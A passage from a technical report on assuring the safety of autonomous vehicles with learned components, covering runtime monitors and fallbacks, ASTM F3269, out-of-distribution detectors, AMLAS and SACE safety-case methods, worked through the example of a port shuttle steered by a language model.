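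Whether real roads resemble the left or the right column is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. The Good-Turing formula can help answer it. Both tests produce about 1,000 surprises. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would occur exactly once, so the estimated share of further surprises that would be of a new kind is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would occur exactly once, and the estimate is 99 per cent. A developer with good records can therefore tell the two cases apart, subject to the weaknesses already described.

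The heavy tail also does not by itself make a vehicle unsafe. Both vehicles start with the same rate of one surprise per million miles, and a failure counts in a test whether or not anyone had listed it. If that rate were within the limit, an authority would have no reason to reject the vehicle just because its failures were all different. The heavy tail matters when the rate is too high and has to be reduced. It also matters when the limit is too strict to verify by testing, as it is for the shuttle. Engineers would then normally support the safety claim by analysing the causes of failure, and that analysis is weaker when the list of causes cannot be completed.

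A developer may be able to fix many kinds of surprise at once, whereas Koopman's arithmetic assumes that each repair removes only one. Better training data for yellow clothing, for example, might help with raincoats, vests and umbrellas, including combinations that nobody has recorded. However, Koopman now warns that retraining may not fix even the failure it targets, citing a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses.

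Narrowing the operational design domain removes many surprises without anyone having to identify them. The port's fence keeps out cyclists, children and most animals, along with anything unusual they might do. Waymo's response to the flood worked the same way. But a fence does not stop smoke, and Koopman expects new surprises to keep coming because the world changes.

Simulation can make rare events common. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* uses the example of one car following another. In random testing, almost every trip is uneventful. If the leading car brakes abruptly on one trip in 10,000, a simulator can make it do so on one in ten. Counting each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash keeps the estimated crash rate correct for normal driving. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues developed a more elaborate method for estimating the probability of dangerous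 events in simulation in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*.

Such methods work well for rare values of something the simulator already includes, such as how hard a car brakes. But simulation "only tests things you have thought of", as Koopman says, so they cannot find a surprise that involves something nobody put into the simulator.

The language model poses a similar problem, since a search for dangerous answers covers only the prompts that someone tries. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that users can find new failures even after developers have trained the model on every failure they discovered. It proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophic output over a distribution of inputs. For the shuttle, that distribution would have to include scene descriptions of situations that have not yet arisen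 in the port.

Koopman doesn't think a vehicle has to handle every surprise by itself. Robotaxi companies already use remote assistants, people who respond when a car requests help. This works only if the car can detect when it needs help, which is a task for out-of-distribution detectors, and if the assistant understands the scene, has time to act and responds correctly.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator. The car then drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

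## Bounding the system around a component that is not bounded

A developer who can't list all the ways a component might fail may still be able to limit how those failures affect the vehicle. In runtime assurance, a complex controller, such as the shuttle's language model, proposes an action, and a simpler runtime monitor checks it. If the action is unsafe, a verified fallback takes control.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) attributes to a 2001 article by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally wanted a safe way to test new controllers and update control software while it was running. The fallback can be much less capable than the controller it replaces, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental. The shuttle's brake controller,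 for example, can't find a way around a parked crane, but as a fallback it only has to stop the vehicle.

### Why the bound holds

A state is recoverable if the fallback, starting from that state, would keep the shuttle safe from then on. Suppose the monitor checks the shuttle ten times a second and accepts a proposal only if every state the shuttle could reach by the next check is recoverable. A shuttle that starts in a recoverable state will still be in one at the next check. The monitor then either accepts another proposal or hands control to the fallback, which can keep the shuttle safe because the state is recoverable. The same reasoning applies to every later check.

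This argument assumes nothing about the language model, which could propose manoeuvres at random. But it does require four things of the rest of the system:

- The monitor can sense the hazard.
- It acts early enough.
- The fallback is safe from every state in which the monitor may call it.
- The monitor does not fail together with the component it guards.

### The shuttle's stopping distance

Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 5 m/s, the brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after a person comes within range of the monitor's sensor, and the shuttle then slows at 2 m/s². It needs

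5 × 0.5 + 5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 2.5 + 6.25 = 8.75 metres

to stop. If someone is standing in its path at that distance, the monitor must brake immediately, whatever the language model says. Adding 2 metres of clearance and half a metre for position error brings the threshold to 11.25 metres.

The half-second has to cover every step. If the monitor waits up to 0.1 seconds for its next check, takes 0.15 seconds to process the sensor data and allows 0.2 seconds for the brake controller, only 0.05 seconds remain. The monitor can't wait for the language model, which takes a second to produce a decision.

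Small errors use up the margin quickly. Without the added clearance, a shuttle that brakes 0.2 seconds late hits the person at 2 m/s. If worn brakes slow it at only 1.5 m/s², it hits them at 2.5 m/s, half its top speed. If the person is walking towards the shuttle at 1.5 m/s, they cover 4.5 metres in the three seconds it takes to stop, so the monitor would have to start braking when they are 13.25 metres apart.

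If a worker steps out from behind a container 4 metres ahead, it is too late to brake. The monitor therefore has to assume that someone might step out of a hidden space, and slow the shuttle beforehand. At 2 m/s the shuttle can stop in 2 metres.

### The safe-distance rule for road traffic

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, includes a similar calculation for a car following another. The minimum distance is

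d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the car behind, ρ its reaction time, a the most it might accelerate during that time, and b the braking it is sure to achieve afterwards. The car ahead travels at v_f and might brake as hard as B.

With a stationary obstacle and no acceleration, the formula gives the same 8.75 metres for the shuttle. If the shuttle can accelerate at 1 m/s² during the delay, the distance rises to 10.2 metres. If the obstacle is a truck moving ahead at 5 m/s that might brake at 6 m/s², that distance falls to 8.1 metres, because the truck also needs distance to stop.

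RSS is meant to keep an automated car from causing a collision, though another driver may still hit it. The shuttle's top-level claim is stricter because it counts every serious injury the shuttle causes physically, even if the worker behaved recklessly. RSS also takes positions and speeds as given, so it does not protect a person the sensors have missed.

### ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM codified this kind of arrangement for unmanned aircraft in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard uses the term "complex function" for any function that has not gone through accepted design assurance, which could be a neural network or a commercial part whose source code is unavailable. The developer surrounds the complex function with an input manager that validates data, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function.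 These parts must reach the assurance level set by the safety assessment, based on the hazards the complex function could cause.

F3269 separates the limit that the system must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. If the system crosses the limit, the runtime assurance has failed. The distance between the threshold and the limit must allow for every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery.

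The standard also defines where the protection applies. Let each D_M be the set of conditions in which one of the monitors provably detects misbehaviour, and each D_R the set in which one of the recovery functions provably keeps the system safe. The coverage is

D = (D_R1 ∪ D_R2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …),

and the developer must ensure that the system operates only inside it. If thick fog cuts the range of the shuttle's monitor to 8 metres, the shuttle may not run at full speed in that fog, even though its brakes work perfectly.

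ASTM expects developers to be able to upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. For the shuttle, retraining the language model would then not invalidate the proof about braking. But the model's error rate still matters if the monitor sometimes misses an unsafe proposal.

### When the monitor and the model fail together

Suppose the language model makes 100 proposals an hour while someone is nearby, 1 in 1,000 of them is unsafe, and the monitor misses 1 in 10,000 of the unsafe ones. If the misses are independent of the model's errors, unsafe proposals get through at a rate of

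100 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ per hour.

If one in ten of these seriously injures someone, the injury rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the shuttle's limit. To meet the limit, the monitor could miss at most 1 unsafe proposal in 100,000. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that takes about 300,000 unsafe proposals without a miss. Testers can feed unsafe proposals directly to the monitor's program instead of waiting for the model to make them. But testing the monitor's sensors requires real people in real weather.

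If fog raises the monitor's miss rate to 5 per cent, the hourly rate becomes 100 × 10⁻³ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻³, which is 500 times the rate in clear air. If 1 per cent of operating hours are foggy, the average over all hours is 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and fog accounts for more than four-fifths of it.

Fog may also make the language model worse, because the model relies on a description of what the cameras see. If p is the chance that a proposal is unsafe and m the chance that the monitor misses an unsafe one, both depend on the weather, and

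P(unsafe and missed) = average of p × average of m + Cov(p, m).

The covariance Cov(p, m) is positive when the same conditions raise both p and m. Suppose fog makes unsafe proposals ten times as common. Multiplying the two averages, even if both are measured accurately, gives 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the correct figure is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, about eight times as high. It is safer to measure both rates separately for each kind of weather, and to stop the shuttle when a visibility sensor detects conditions in which the monitor has not been shown to work.

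Dependence is worst when the monitor and the controller use the same detector. In the self-parking car that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance studied, the emergency brake activates when the learned object detector finds an obstacle within a critical distance, so it will not activate for a pedestrian the detector misses. To reduce shared faults, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or types of sensor. The shuttle's monitor could use a laser scanner and treat any solid object in the shuttle's path as a person. That would remove the errors it shares with the camera network, although fog affects lasers too.

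### An aircraft cannot stop

An aircraft needs a fallback that it can carry out while still flying. US Air Force F-16s already have one, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts a crash. ASTM includes this kind of system as an example in F3269, with the human pilot as the complex function, because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or lose consciousness.

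Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more general system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Its fallback is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. From the current state x, the software simulates this turn for T seconds and calculates a margin:

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ(T)), smallest h(φ(θ)) for θ from 0 to T }.

Here φ(θ) is the aircraft's simulated state θ seconds into the turn, h is its distance from the nearest limit, and h_b shows whether it has completed the turn. The state is recoverable if h_I is not negative. Instead of switching abruptly, the system blends the two commands:

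command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, with λ = exp(−β × max(0, h_I)).

The value of λ is close to 0 far from a limit and equals 1 at the limit. The constant β determines how late the system intervenes.

The radius of a level turn is V² ÷ (g tan φ), where V is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and φ the bank angle. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, that is about 2.4 kilometres. A jet flying straight at a boundary would have to begin its turn at least that far away, while the shuttle can wait until it is 8.75 metres from an obstacle. A level turn is safe only while the aircraft has fuel and the airspace is clear, so the operator still needs a way to land the aircraft.

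The X-62 completed all 14 test points on five flights in September 2024, while a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. It stayed above its floor of 18,700 feet, below its ceiling of 22,700 feet, and inside its permitted airspace. It exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real control surfaces responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Singletary and colleagues say that the safety guarantee depends on the model, which treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind.

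These flights show that the method works on a full-size aircraft, but 14 passes are weak evidence about its failure rate. Even if the tests had been a random sample of real flights, they would rule out only failure probabilities above about 19 per cent. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) says that developmental flight tests cover few encounters, and that engineers use them to improve a system rather than to show that it meets strict safety requirements.

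In April 2026 an AI agent flew the X-62 on 27 intercepts of another aircraft over eight flights, with a safety pilot aboard, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. A parallel programme tested rules meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by the user. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* does not give the number of interventions or failures, so it provides no evidence of how well those rules worked.

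### When braking is the danger

A car can stop, but braking hard on a motorway may cause a collision. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, make the same point about a taxiing aircraft that stops on a runway.

Suppose a car and a truck behind it both travel at 25 m/s, 30 metres apart. The car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 39 metres. The truck driver takes a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s², so the truck needs 87.5 metres to stop. It would have to be at least 48 metres behind the car to avoid hitting it. If the car instead brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by less than 4 metres and the truck doesn't hit it. But the car now needs 104 metres to stop, so the gentler fallback requires better sensors that let the car's monitor detect the hazard much earlier.

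Before a manoeuvre, the monitor can also check whether the fallback will remain available. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes existing methods that check this along with future collisions and road boundaries. It proposes also checking whether the vehicle could still finish its mission after a command, for example without entering restricted areas or exceeding its remaining budget. At the port, a manoeuvre could avoid collisions but leave the shuttle stuck on a vehicle crossing, where stopping is unsafe.

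False alarms matter for safety as well as convenience. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly triggers the brakes on 1 check in 10,000, the shuttle stops suddenly 3.6 times an hour. If even one stop in 100,000 seriously injures a standing passenger, false alarms alone cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ serious injuries per hour, 360 times the shuttle's limit. F3269 advises developers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching between the complex function and the fallback. The shuttle could, for example, wait until its path has been clear for three seconds before moving again.

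### Hazards that need a learned monitor

For some hazards, only another learned component can do the monitor's job. A laser scanner can detect a person standing in the road, but it can't tell whether a police officer is signalling the vehicle to stop. Cima and colleagues give the example of a system that uses a neural network to find other aircraft in camera images. A monitor able to recognise an aircraft that the network missed would be about as complex as the network itself, and at least as hard to verify. They argue that in such cases developers would do better to put that effort into the monitored system.

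They also point out that a perfect monitor does not ensure that the complex component does its job. If a language model constantly proposed unsafe manoeuvres, the monitor would block them and the shuttle would stay parked. Where stopping is safe, this is more a problem of usefulness than of safety. For a collision-avoidance system, it is a safety problem, because the system protects people only when it works.

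Monitoring can also interfere with what a learned controller does well. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two ways of protecting small drones whose satellite navigation had become unreliable, both using worst-case estimates of the drones' positions. Restricting the learned controller's actions gave no measurable improvement in safety. Giving the controller the worst-case positions as input reduced near mid-air collisions by 90 per cent, because it could then use the multi-step avoidance it had learned.

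That is a large improvement, but it does not bound the controller's behaviour, because safety still depends on how the controller responds to the corrected input. A developer could combine the two methods, using corrected inputs to make dangerous situations rarer and an independent monitor to handle those that remain.

### Out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data a learned component was trained on. A detector for such inputs can act as a monitor by warning that the component may be unreliable, even if nobody knows the right answer. Hodge and colleagues list several causes of such inputs, including blurred cameras, more fog than the developers expected, and training data that omitted conditions too dangerous or expensive to record.

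The simplest detectors measure a few properties of an image. Cima and colleagues suggest average brightness, contrast and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). If these fall outside the range in the training data, the image is unfamiliar. But an image can have normal values for all three and still show something new. Adjusting an image can also hide a problem. For example, brightening a dark image can make its average brightness normal without restoring lost detail.

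An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. It usually reconstructs familiar images well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar one. Compression is useful because a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, far too many for most statistical tests. But two different images can look alike after compression. If the compressed data have the wrong distribution, so do the originals, but the originals can also have the wrong distribution when the compressed data do not.

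Each of these methods calculates a score rather than giving a certain yes or no, and the developer chooses a threshold. Raising it causes fewer false alarms but lets more unfamiliar images through. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, then measure how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. On a shuttle that processes ten images a second, rejecting the other 5 per cent would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average.

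Even a much better detector can give mostly false alarms. Suppose it flags 99 per cent of unfamiliar images and 1 per cent of familiar ones, and 1 image in 10,000 is unfamiliar. Out of a million images, it correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags 9,999, so about 99 per cent of its alarms are false. Requiring several alarms in a row helps only partly, because consecutive images are similar.

The detection rate is hard to establish for a different reason. The zero-failure rule requires a representative sample of the unfamiliar images that the shuttle will encounter, which nobody can collect in advance. Researchers use substitutes, such as images from another data set, so a published detection rate applies to those images and may not hold at the port.

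Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers also do not always coincide. The network may correctly detect a person in an unusual vest, or miss one in an ordinary scene because it learned that part of its training data badly. A detector that only measures how unusual an image is would not flag the ordinary scene.

Engineers disagree about how much to rely on these detectors. Cima and colleagues describe an experimental taxiing system that can stop an aircraft for three reasons: its position is too far off, a conventional vision program gives a different result from the neural network, or an autoencoder flags the image as unfamiliar. The system's developers did not trust the autoencoder to enforce safety. Cima and colleagues, however, consider such detection essential and say it needs the same kind of statistical analysis as the network. For the shuttle, it is safer to use a detector to slow down early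 or call the control room, and to rely on the distance monitor for emergency braking.

### Can a monitor lower the required assurance?

The UK's military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, accepts the principle that a learned component may need less rigorous evidence if a monitor prevents it from causing a catastrophe. Its guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), says that design choices can reduce the criticality of AI elements, and gives safety monitors built with traditional techniques as an example. It advises applicants to make such choices as far as practicable, but still requires enough evidence for whatever level of assurance applies.

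The civil regulators sound stricter. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower assurance level just because a learned component is part of a larger system. They report that the FAA likewise did not relax its requirements for the neural network that suggests cruising altitudes just because it was a software sub-component.

These positions are compatible. EASA and the FAA, as reported, do not accept a lower assurance level just because a network is placed inside a larger system, while the Military Aviation Authority accepts an independent monitor with a safe fallback as a reason for one. The level depends on the worst credible result of a failure, which such a monitor can change but placement inside a larger system does not.

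Cima and colleagues say that a neural network, together with its tracking software and out-of-distribution detector, needs a high assurance level, which an F3269-type monitor cannot reduce. They also note that EASA did not recognise the 2017 edition of F3269 as an acceptable means of compliance. However, their report is not binding, most of the work dates from 2020 and 2021, and they leave open whether future work could find ways to give credit for runtime assurance. Their conclusion is well founded for detecting other aircraft, where no simple monitor can recognise what the network missed, but it is less convincing as a general rule.

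The FAA's view of F3269 is also unsettled. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the thinking behind the standard's second revision, and one of them works for the FAA, but that does not commit the agency to accepting a lower level.

The shuttle's developer could argue for a lower level for the language model if the monitor has its own scanner and the shuttle can stop safely wherever the monitor might trigger a stop. The monitor, the scanner and the brakes would then need the higher level. If the monitor gets its positions from the camera network instead, that network needs the higher level too, and the developer must again count the people the network misses.

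## How a safety case argues about a learned component

The shuttle's developer can prove how much distance the vehicle needs to stop, count the people the detector misses, and restrict what the language model can order. Someone then has to argue from these results that injuries will stay within the limit. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, covers the part of that argument about a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presents the first version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a worked example, a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car.

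### AMLAS, stage by stage

In each of the six stages of AMLAS, the developer produces documents and uses them to fill in a template argument, which has blanks for the component, its requirements and its evidence. The templates use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing claims, assumptions and evidence as linked boxes.

| Stage | Takes in | Claims | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | The component meets its share of the safety requirements in the defined environment | Whether the system-level analysis found the right requirements |
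| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | The machine-learning requirements capture their intent, and the model meets them | Which metrics represent safety |
| 3. Data | The machine-learning requirements | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | How much of each property safety demands |
| 4. Learning | Development data and internal test data | The model and the way it was trained are suitable, and it passes internal tests | How it performs on data its developers never had |
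| 5. Verification | The finished model and separate verification data | The model meets each requirement on new data | How closely those data match service |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model, the onboard computer and a log of assumptions | The component still meets its requirements on the vehicle, and someone handles broken assumptions | Changes that nobody monitors |

In the first stage, engineers decide what the vehicle needs from the component, whatever technology it uses. For the stop-sign detector, they ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, and how many signs the car will pass. Each sign appears in many video frames, so they convert these figures into a requirement per frame. When a stop sign is within 80 metres, the detector must report it in the correct location in 95 per cent of frames. Fewer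 than 1 per cent of frames may contain a report of a non-existent sign, and reported positions must be within 1.2 metres of the true ones.

The 95 per cent could apply to each sign separately or to all frames pooled together. Under the first reading, the car gets many correct reports of every sign it approaches. Under the second, the detector could miss one sign in twenty completely and still meet the requirement.

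In the second stage, the developer translates these requirements into quantities that machine-learning tools measure. The example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90. For one type of sign, average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of reports that are correct) against recall (the share of real signs found). A detector can reach this score and still break a safety requirement. One that finds 92 per cent of signs and makes no false reports scores about 0.92, but it misses 8 per cent of signs when the limit is 5 per cent. Paterson and colleagues tell developers to show that the chosen threshold satisfies the original requirements, and they list how to define precise metrics as an open question. For the shuttle, it seems simpler to set a limit on missed people directly.

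The same score has to hold across different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. With three or four levels of each, there are 1,728 combinations, and the third stage requires samples of every viable one. In the example, the pictures come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so the developer has to remove signs that British roads do not have. The developer also adds synthetic pictures of heavy rain because the dataset has too few.

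In the fourth stage, the developer trains many candidate models, which differ because training involves chance, and picks the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false reports. Luck has usually raised the chosen model's score a little on the test data used to choose it, so the fifth stage needs separate data and people who took no part in the development.

These verification data deliberately include many difficult cases, such as fog combined with low light. This helps the developer find weaknesses, but it makes the overall miss rate in the test a poor estimate of the rate in service. Suppose a detector misses 4 per cent of people in fog and 0.1 per cent in clear air. If half of the verification scenes are foggy, it misses 2.05 per cent of people in the test. If only 1 per cent of encounters in service happen in fog, it will miss about 0.14 per cent in service. To estimate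 the service rate, the developer has to weight the miss rate for each condition by how often that condition occurs in service, or collect a separate random sample from operation.

The last stage covers the move to the vehicle. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely, so testers repeat the verification on that computer. Monitoring in service can also uncover hazards that the original analysis missed, as Paterson and colleagues report for a learned system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer. The system could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the developers had to go back to their hazard analysis.

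AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after deployment. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional networks, not large language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to models that learn by trial and error. The shuttle's language model fits the verification stage fairly well because it chooses among six answers, like a classifier. The data and learning stages are harder because the developer probably bought the model and has neither its training data nor a record of how its maker trained it. The argument therefore has to rely more on verification.

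Engineers have completed the AMLAS process for several real components. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and reports that AMLAS produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* also lists a satellite system that detects wildfires and a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. These examples are good evidence that the process can be used in practice, but they don't show whether systems built this way have fewer accidents.

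### The component inside the whole system

The first AMLAS argument assumes that someone has already found the right safety requirements for the component. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes how to support that assumption. Engineers apply SACE from the whole vehicle down to its subsystems, then use AMLAS for the learned components.

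The top-level claim in SACE is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument divides this into one claim for operation inside the defined conditions and another for operation outside them. The shuttle's defined conditions include visibility of at least 50 metres, so the case also has to cover the minutes after fog reduces visibility to 30 metres while the shuttle is moving.

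Engineers describe each hazardous scenario as a situation, a state of the environment and a decision. For example, the shuttle approaches the west gate, someone is crossing in low sun, and the shuttle decides to proceed. Including the decision brings the language model into the hazard analysis from the start. The engineers then write rules for safe operation, divide them into requirements for each level of the design, and check whether the design itself has introduced new ways to fail. This check should reveal, for example, whether the shuttle's detector and monitor share a power supply.

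The description of the operating conditions needs enough detail to include differences that matter for safety, but too many entries make the analysis unmanageable. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the description for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for children and adults, and that a laser scanner may not detect a translucent door. They accept that nobody can list every scenario in an open environment such as a city street, so they want systems that can adapt safely to unplanned events.

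SACE does not define "sufficiently safe", so the developer has to. The shuttle's developer did so by adopting a limit of 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour.

### How to word a claim about a stochastic component

A developer might first write:

> The language model never chooses a manoeuvre that takes the shuttle towards a reported person.

If the model picks its answers at random, any manoeuvre with a probability above zero will eventually come up, so this claim is almost certainly false. No number of successful tests could establish it anyway. The developer can replace "never" with a rate:

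> The language model chooses such a manoeuvre in at most one encounter in 1,000.

This still does not say which encounters count. A test track with one dummy in bright light would give a different rate from the port in November. The rate also depends on the model's version and temperature setting. A claim that a reviewer can check would read:

> Version 4 of the language model, run at temperature 0.2, chooses a manoeuvre that takes the shuttle towards a reported person in at most one encounter in 1,000. This limit applies to encounters inside the operational design domain, in the mix that occurs at the port.

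An ordinary safety case can claim that a learned component's probability of making an unsafe choice in an encounter is below 1 in 1,000, because that statement is either true or false even though it is about a probability. The confidence level describes how strongly the evidence supports the claim. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 independent encounters without an unsafe choice support it at 95 per cent confidence. Stating the probability and the confidence separately helps because more testing can raise the confidence without changing the claim.

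Claims about the frozen detector need the same kind of wording even though it is deterministic, because its miss rate also depends on the mix of encounters. The developer can still use "always" where they have a proof. For example, the program that reads the language model's answer always passes on one of six manoeuvres.

### The shuttle's argument as a tree

The tree below connects the developer's claims about the shuttle's main hazard, which is moving towards a person it has not detected or has not taken into account. An encounter again means someone is in the shuttle's path. The tree uses assumed rates of two encounters an hour and one serious injury for every ten times the shuttle fails to stop for someone.

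- **Top-level claim.** Inside its operational design domain, the shuttle seriously injures or kills a person at most 10⁻⁷ times per operating hour. *Deductive: this follows by arithmetic from the four claims below and the two assumptions.*
  - **Detector.** It fails to report the person in at most 1 encounter in 1,000.
    - Evidence: 3,000 encounters at the port without a miss. *Statistical.*
  - **Restricted language model.** When the detector has reported the person, the model orders a manoeuvre towards them in at most 1 encounter in 1,000.
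    - Evidence: a proof that the output is always one of six manoeuvres. *Deductive.*
    - Evidence: 3,000 different recorded encounters without an unsafe choice. *Statistical.*
  - **Monitor.** When an order is unsafe, the monitor fails to command a stop in time in at most 1 case in 10,000.
    - Evidence: a proof that the shuttle stops short of any object the laser scanner reports at the threshold distance, if the brakes work. *Deductive.*
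    - Evidence: 30,000 staged approaches in which the scanner reported the dummy in time. *Statistical.*
  - **Brakes.** They fail to respond to at most 1.1 commands in 10 million.
    - Evidence: failure rates of the valves and the air supply, combined in a fault tree. *Statistical for the rates, deductive for the combination.*

An unsafe order comes from a missed person or a wrong choice, and it causes harm only if the monitor fails as well. The expected rate of serious injuries from this route is therefore at most

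2 × (10⁻³ + 10⁻³) × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Brake failures add 2 × 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.1 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, bringing the total to 6.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is within the limit. Testing the top-level claim directly would take 30 million hours without a serious injury, whereas the 3,000 encounters for the detector take about 1,500 hours. Testing the monitor takes 1,000 hours if a test team stages one approach every two minutes.

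Using several tests does not weaken the result. If the arithmetic and assumptions are right but the top-level claim is false, at least one claim beneath it must be false. If that claim rests on one of the three tests, that test had at most a 5 per cent chance of finishing without a failure.

The saving depends on a judgement, neither deductive nor statistical, that the staged approaches resemble the situations in which the shuttle actually gives unsafe orders. Suppose that in one encounter in 100,000 a person is lying on the ground and neither the camera network nor the scanner reports them. This alone would cause 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per hour, 20 times the limit. The 3,000 encounters would have only a 3 per cent chance of including such a person, and 30,000 staged approaches to an upright dummy would include none.

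### Defeaters and residual doubt

The person on the ground is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in the safety case. In an eliminative argument, engineers build confidence by listing defeaters and removing them one at a time. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed this method at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

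| Defeater | What it attacks | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden stop can injure a standing passenger | The top-level claim | Seats with belts |
| All 3,000 encounters took place in summer | The evidence for the detector | Repeat the test in winter, or run the shuttle only in summer |
| The dummies stood upright, but the detector mostly misses people who are crouching or lying down | The inference from the staged approaches to the monitor's failure rate | Stage approaches in the postures the detector misses |
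| Something nobody has thought of makes the detector miss people | The claim for the detector | Limit how often it can happen |

The arithmetic in the tree is correct, but the tree omits the risk that a sudden stop will injure a standing passenger, and that omission is enough to invalidate it. If one sudden stop in 100,000 seriously injures someone, as in the earlier example of false alarms, one false alarm every 100 hours uses up the whole limit.

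Engineers can't remove the last doubt in the table by investigating its cause, because nobody knows the cause. But a test counts every miss, whatever caused it, so the 3,000 encounters without a miss also put an upper bound on how often unforeseen causes make the detector miss someone. This bound holds as long as the encounters are a random sample and the port does not change.

Proponents of eliminative argument sometimes report progress as a count, such as nine of twelve defeaters removed. This count is useful for tracking work, but it is not a probability. A developer could improve the ratio by adding trivial defeaters and removing them, and a single remaining defeater can matter more than all the others.

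Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby give defeaters a central place in Assurance 2.0, their proposal for more rigorous safety cases. They want every step above the level of evidence to be deductive, so that if the claims below are true, the claim above must be true. Uncertainty then has to appear explicitly in a premise or a piece of evidence. The shuttle's tree mostly has this form, and the assumption about two encounters an hour is a premise that can be checked against the port's records.

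Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. A good detector might miss 1 person in 10,000 and a bad one 1 in 500. In a test of 100 encounters, the good detector would have a 99 per cent chance of missing no one and the bad one an 82 per cent chance, so a pass is weak evidence of which one the developer has. Over 3,000 encounters, the chances of passing fall to 74 per cent and 0.25 per cent, which makes a pass about 300 times as likely from the good detector.

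The finished argument should be strong enough that no credible new information would change the decision. The developer has to write down the doubts that remain and explain why the risk they carry is acceptable. For the shuttle, one such doubt might be whether fewer than one person in a million at the port lies down in the road. An authority can disagree with the developer's judgment only if the developer has stated it.

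### UL 4600 and evidence from the field

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of vehicles that operate without human supervision. The third and current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added autonomous trucks to the scope, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

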